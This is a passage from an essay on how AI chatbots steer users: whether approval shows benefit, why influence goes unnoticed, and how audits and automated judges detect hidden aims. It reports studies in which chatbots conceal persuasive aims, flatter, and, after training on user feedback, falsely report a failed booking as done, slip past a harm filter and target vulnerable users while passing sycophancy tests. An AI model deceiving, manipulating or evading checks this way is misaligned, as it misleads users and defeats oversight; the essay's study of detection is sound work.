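The study doesn't show that people approve at the time, for example with a thumbs up, and regret it later. The researchers could examine only single conversations, so they could see regret only if a user came back to the same conversation and expressed it. In the main sample, they found signs of actions that users' values didn't support in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270, and signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048%, or about 720. They think both figures are probably underestimates.

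Most of the people who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them. They are in the same position as Bob the believer, and their approval is very weak evidence that the conversation did them good. The people who regretted their messages could at least judge by something outside the conversation, such as a partner who had stopped answering.

### Which endorsements count as evidence

Approval is evidence that steering served someone well only if they would have been less likely to approve had it served them badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop's recommendations suit half its customers, and that 90% of those customers and 80% of the rest say they are glad. Ruth's saying she is glad then raises the chance that the book suited her from 50% to only about 53%. If only 30% of the rest said they were glad, the chance would rise to 75%.

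A researcher could find out which situation is closer to the truth by randomly assigning half of a group to be steered towards sagas and half towards detective stories, then asking everyone some months later how pleased they were and which kind they preferred. If both halves were equally pleased and each preferred what it had got, their approval would be little help in deciding which book to recommend. A fluent defence of a choice doesn't settle the matter either, since participants in the choice blindness experiments defended faces they had turned down. In the book experiment, most people who had kept their book still kept it after the explanation, but they had only just chosen it and hadn't tried the alternative.

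Approval is more informative when people know how they themselves were steered, have tried or seriously considered the other option, and have had time away from whatever steered them. It should also be easy for them to change their minds, because someone who would have to admit an expensive mistake has a reason to keep approving of the choice.

Approval given in advance avoids a different problem, because the steering can't have produced it. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70% said they did. Sugden objects that almost anyone could agree to this, and that the question itself nudged people by first saying that many believe they have such an issue. He would rather see how many people use tools that restrain them, such as the "panic button" that lets online gamblers lock themselves out of their accounts. At one British betting firm with 2.7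 million online users, gamblers locked about 3,000 accounts a week this way.

Advance approval has limits too, because people can't always foresee what they will come to value. Diana on her couch, for example, would refuse the trainer. Advance approval is most convincing when the person also approves afterwards, as Luke and Ted do, and it covers only what the person agreed to. If Ruth asks the chatbot in January to push her towards longer books, it has her permission to recommend a saga in June, but not to choose the saga whose publisher pays the most.

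## The conditions that make influence invisible

Ruth can object to the publisher's payment only if she finds out about it. There is a general argument that her own experience won't reveal it, and that her chances will get worse as companies train their chatbots:

1. To notice that an influence changed her choice, a person must compare it with the choice she would have made otherwise.
2. People rarely have that comparison.
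3. Other clues, such as a pushy tone or an obvious aim, can disappear while some of the effect remains.
4. Training a system on its users' approval pushes it to remove those clues.

The argument is largely right that people can see little of what they would otherwise have chosen. But it underestimates the drawbacks of hiding for whoever is doing the steering, and its claim about training is true of only some kinds of training.

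### What people notice without a comparison

People can notice an attempt to influence them without knowing what they would otherwise have chosen. Readers in the book experiment had no way of knowing this, yet under plain persuasion, 80.1% of the books that suspicious readers picked out were sponsored. Some of the Reddit users in the study by Noshin and colleagues had theories about why ChatGPT flattered them. A few blamed training on human feedback, and many thought that OpenAI had done it on purpose to keep subscribers. A user can hold either theory without knowing whether the flattery ever changed her mind.

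Noticing the effect is harder, but the first premise is too strong if it requires Ruth to see what she would have chosen otherwise, which nobody can. She needs only an estimate, and sometimes she has a decent one. If she has ignored family sagas for twenty years and buys one after ten minutes with a chatbot that praised little else, she has good reason to suspect that it influenced her. Remembering an earlier view also helps, although the students who changed their minds about busing misremembered theirs. A note she wrote before opening the chat ("detective story, not too long") would be more reliable. It would show that she had changed her mind, but not whether the chatbot had steered her or just told her something useful.

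People are much better at recognising manipulation when they can compare a manipulative reply with a neutral one. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29 about dark patterns, a term from web design for interfaces that trick or pressure people. In each of 11 scenarios, participants read a manipulative and a neutral reply to the same message and said whether either felt manipulative or deceptive. They recognised the manipulation in 310 of 374 cases (83%). However, the paper also reports that each person recognised it in an average of about 7.5 of the 11 scenarios, or 68%. The higher figure may include cases where participants agreed only after the interviewer had explained the pattern.

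Both figures are far above the 22.3% of readers who reported bias under plain persuasion in the book experiment. The interviewer's question must have made people more alert, but the neutral reply seems to have mattered too. One participant at first liked a chatbot that praised a user for stopping medication, then read the more careful reply and felt "deceived by the first answer". Outside an interview, nobody supplies the second reply. Users can get something similar by asking another chatbot the same question, so they lack the comparison partly because they don't look for it.

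### What hiding costs

In the book experiment, people chose sponsored books 34.4 percentage points more often with the persuasive chatbot than with the one that only listed those books first. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to conceal its aim, the gap was 13.8 points. Concealed persuasion still had an effect, but it was 60% smaller.

The concealed chatbot got little extra secrecy in return for persuading less. Compared with the chatbot that merely listed sponsored books first, detection accuracy was 14.3 points higher under plain persuasion and 5.9 points higher under concealment. For each point of persuasion, detection accuracy rose by about 0.42 points under plain persuasion and 0.43 under concealment. The estimates are too rough to show that these ratios are equal, but the concealed chatbot seems to have been harder to detect mainly because it persuaded less. The eight-week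 experiment had a similar result.

Much of the persuasion may have come from the clues themselves. When Salvi and colleagues adjusted for the chatbots' tactics and wording, the 20.5-point gap between plain and concealed persuasion shrank to 1.7 points. This is only a correlation, but it is plausible. If so, a shop that cut the four warm sentences about the saga would also lose their effect on Ruth.

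Whether a shop profits from concealing its steering depends on what happens when customers notice. Suppose the shop earns one dollar from each extra sponsored sale and loses two dollars' worth of goodwill with each customer who notices. If we treat the detection scores as numbers of customers, plain persuasion earns about $5.80 per 100 customers and concealment about $2. If the shop loses three dollars with each customer who notices, it loses money either way and would do best to stop steering. With these figures, concealment is never the best policy. It could be if the penalty came all at once, for instance if a regulator stepped in only when complaints passed some threshold.

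### What training on approval rewards

Experiments suggest that training a model on user approval can teach it to conceal things from users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small open model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. Users marked the chatbot down for admitting the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

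The researchers then used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The chatbot stopped lying, but it learned a subtler behaviour that the filter missed. It talked people out of travelling with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

In therapy-style conversations, the researchers made only 2% of the simulated users reward the chatbot for encouraging things like drug use. The chatbot learned to identify these users from their background descriptions and encourage such behavior, while giving everyone else sound advice. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, it scored about the same as before training.

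No real people took part, and the simulated users rewarded what the researchers had set them up to reward. The premise also has a gap, because approval gives a system no reason to keep an influence that earns no approval. If customers dislike a chatbot that pushes the saga, the simplest way to please them is to stop pushing it. Concealment requires either a second reward, such as sales, or an influence that people like. With a reward for sales, the system faces the same trade-off as the shop, and it gains by hiding only if it finds tactics that become less visible faster than they become less effective. The instructions in the book experiment didn't produce such tactics, but training tries far more variations than a single prompt does.

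Flattery may not need to be hidden, because people like it. In interviews by Shi and colleagues, 25 people recognised a flattering reply as manipulative, though some may have done so only after an explanation. Eight of them still preferred that reply, compared with one of the 31 people who recognised a reply promoting products as manipulative.

Whether approval favours agreement also depends on whose approval it is. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically when training on a reward makes a model agree more. If, among the replies the model would already give to someone who states a belief, those that endorse the belief have a higher average reward than the rest, training will at first make endorsement more common.

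Human raters seem to favour agreement only slightly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large sets of human ratings. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the gap was often largest where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral claims, voters on a public website favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while paid or recruited annotators in five countries very slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

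Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to messages that invited the chatbot to take over the user's judgement. Selecting replies this way did not much change how often the chatbot took over that judgement.

Models show some deference before any training on approval. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Even models that had only learned to predict text moved towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and moved further when it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. These models mostly didn't drop an answer because the user objected, but every version with later training did. Putting a profile of the user just before the question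 also raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points in a study of 14 models by Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

Developers can also choose not to train directly on approval. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on a chatbot in public use, reports that people tended to click thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common. A system trained on those clicks would learn to flatter, so the developers used predicted clicks only as an extra score for ranking replies.

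When a developer does train on satisfaction, the effect depends on whether the system can tell users apart. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a small model with simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The model couldn't see which ones, and it became more likely to side with everyone. For every 10-point rise in the share of such users, it sided 3 to 4 points more often with people whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. Asking for honesty hardly helped, as the increase was 11 points for people who asked to hear if they were at fault and 13 points for people who made no request. When the model could see what each user wanted, it sided mainly with those who wanted endorsement, much like the model that targeted 2% of its users.

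If a chatbot flatters only some users, two friends who compare their conversations may notice. But if it flatters everyone a little more than it did last year, it will treat both friends alike, and they would need to compare it with the old version to see the change.

### Seven conditions

People often don't notice an AI's influence even when the AI hasn't been trained to hide it. On a search page, an advert has its own slot, and people can learn to skip it. A chatbot can put the advert in the sentence that answers the question, which leaves no boundary between advice and promotion. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) makes this point about travel assistants. A traveller who scans ten hotels can discount the one tagged "sponsored", but there is no place for the tag when the assistant reduces the ten to one sentence of advice.

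People also miss a source's aim when they assume the source is neutral. One person Shi and colleagues interviewed took a possibly biased suggestion as "objective fact", so she never wondered who might gain from it. She rated her knowledge of AI as low, but across the whole group these ratings had no clear link with how many patterns people recognised.

Steering can also look like ordinary help. Only 17 of the 34 participants recognised excessive flattery as manipulation, and 19 recognised a reply that rambled on to prolong the conversation. Those who missed these often took the praise for politeness and the length for thoroughness, or were concentrating on getting an answer. Far more participants, 31, recognised the manipulation when a user asked which colour of light helps people sleep and the chatbot added a list of night lights to buy. What looks ordinary depends on the setting. That user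 had not asked for products, but a bookshop's chatbot is supposed to recommend books, so Ruth sees nothing odd when it does.

When a chatbot omits an option the user doesn't know about, the user can't compare it with the others. If the chatbot undersells the detective story in a dull sentence, Ruth can at least reread that sentence. She can notice that the chatbot left the book out entirely only if she already knows the shop stocks it.

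People can miss a large change in their opinions when it happens in small steps. Someone who would notice her opinion moving 5 points on a 100-point scale may miss thirty moves of 1 point, because each time she compares today's opinion with last week's rather than with her original one. This matters only if the steps add up, and in the eight-week experiment they barely did.

When people hold only a weak view, a new opinion doesn't contradict anything they firmly believe. This probably helps explain why people in the choice blindness experiments noticed fewer changes to their lukewarm answers than to their strong ones.

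When someone being influenced by an AI writes the words herself, she can easily assume the ideas are hers too. People who wrote with a biased autocomplete tool often added examples from their own lives. A writer who rereads such an essay finds her own memories supporting a point the tool suggested, with nothing in the text to show whose point it was.

These conditions need different remedies. A label at least shows where one kind of content ends and another begins, and a note of one's earlier opinion can reveal a gradual change, but neither helps a person discover a book that the chatbot never mentioned.

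### What a comparison of groups reveals

Under plain persuasion, 61.2% of readers chose a sponsored book, compared with 22.4% of those who used the search page. Salvi and colleagues assigned people to these groups at random, so about 22.4% of the persuaded group would have chosen a sponsored book from the search page too. If steering never put anyone off a sponsored book, all of those people are among the 61.2%, and the steering caused the rest of the sponsored choices:

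(61.2 − 22.4) / 61.2 = 0.63, or 63%.

If steering did put some people off, the true figure is higher, because fewer of those who chose a sponsored book would have done so anyway. With 5 such people in every 100, it would be 72%. ("Steering" here includes the move from a search page to a chatbot. Measured against the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, the figure is 56%.)

No buyer can tell whether her own choice is one of the 63% caused by steering. If she knows nothing else, her best guess is that it was, and she has a 37% chance of being wrong. For concealed persuasion, the same calculation puts the share caused by steering at 45%. A buyer in that group who knows nothing else and insists that she would have taken a sponsored book anyway is slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

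An outsider who compares groups doesn't need to know whom the chatbot swayed. The number of users required in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of each group that choose a sponsored book. The 7.85 reflects two conventional standards: an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size (known as 80% power), and a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none.

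| Comparison | Chose a sponsored book | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Plain persuasion and search placement | 61.2% and 22.4% | About 22 |
| Concealed persuasion and chat placement | 40.7% and 26.8% | About 180 |
| Chat placement and search placement | 26.8% and 22.4% | About 1,500 |

Of the readers who encountered concealed persuasion, 85% didn't notice it, but researchers could usually detect it from a few hundred purchases. Small effects are much harder to detect. Salvi and colleagues planned for about 400 people per group, enough to detect a 10-point gap, so they couldn't determine whether moving from a search page to a chatbot has an effect by itself. Detecting an effect as small as the one in the eight-week experiment would take about 13,600 people per group if researchers compared only participants' final answers.

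Averages can also hide steering aimed at a few people. If a chatbot steered only 2% of its users, as strongly as in the book experiment, the share of sponsored choices across all users would rise by 0.7 percentage points. Detecting that rise would take more than 65,000 users per group, but an auditor who knew which 2% to recruit would need only about 29 per group.

### What an audit needs

These calculations assume that someone can randomly assign users to a chatbot with the steering or one without it, then record what they choose. Usually only the company can do that. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) notes that platforms' own experiments give the clearest evidence of effects, but are rare and happen only at the platform's discretion.

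Companies routinely compare versions of a product to see which sells more. Liu explains that this doesn't reveal steering, because an assistant that talks travellers into unsuitable hotels for the commission can raise bookings just as much as one that finds them better hotels. An auditor also needs to know which products pay the company and have some measure of what suits the customer. Salvi and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the sponsored books at random.

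Outsiders can send in pairs of fake customers who behave identically but differ in one detail, such as age. Any consistent difference in treatment must then come from that detail. Liu went further and simulated the customer's decision. A language model playing a traveller considered the same offer twice, once with a message from an assistant that knew about its commission and once with only the bare facts. Over 143 pairs, the assistant's message raised acceptances by 7.7 percentage points, a net gain of 11 bookings. Liu had picked close decisions that a small push could change, and some of the gain may come from sales talk in general rather than the commission. Simulated travellers also can't show how much real ones would be swayed.

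To find omissions, an auditor needs a list of everything the chatbot could have mentioned. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026) compared AI recommendations of restaurants, cafes and bars with a complete census of the market, which makes it possible to count the places the AI never recommended. Such comparisons require accurate name matching. Venues that appeared with outside data providers seemed at first to have an advantage, but it disappeared once the researchers corrected matching errors.

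It is cheaper to have another language model check a chatbot's replies for a hidden aim. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested this method on a set of replies, half of which had such an aim, for example to promote a product or a political view. The automated judges did fairly well when they were told what kind of aim to look for. They did worse with only a general instruction. One missed 52% of the replies with a hidden aim, and another wrongly flagged 66% of the replies without one. Stronger models weren't consistently better, even though these were easy cases in which the aim was plain from a single reply. The paper argues that laws against manipulative AI, such as the European ban, will be difficult to enforce until detection improves.

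Steering is even harder to detect because it is rare. One of the better judges, when told what to look for, caught 88% of steered replies and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. If 1 reply in 100 contains steering, that judge would correctly flag 88 of every 10,000 replies and wrongly flag 990. Only about 8% of its flags would be right, and somebody would have to check all 1,078.

Even this judge could help compare groups of replies. Given replies from two versions of a chatbot, identical except that one has the hidden aim, it would flag 10.8% from one and 10% from the other. About 24,000 replies from each version would usually be enough to reveal that difference, though nobody could tell which flagged replies contained the steering. But the auditor would need a version without the hidden aim, and would probably have to ask the company for it.
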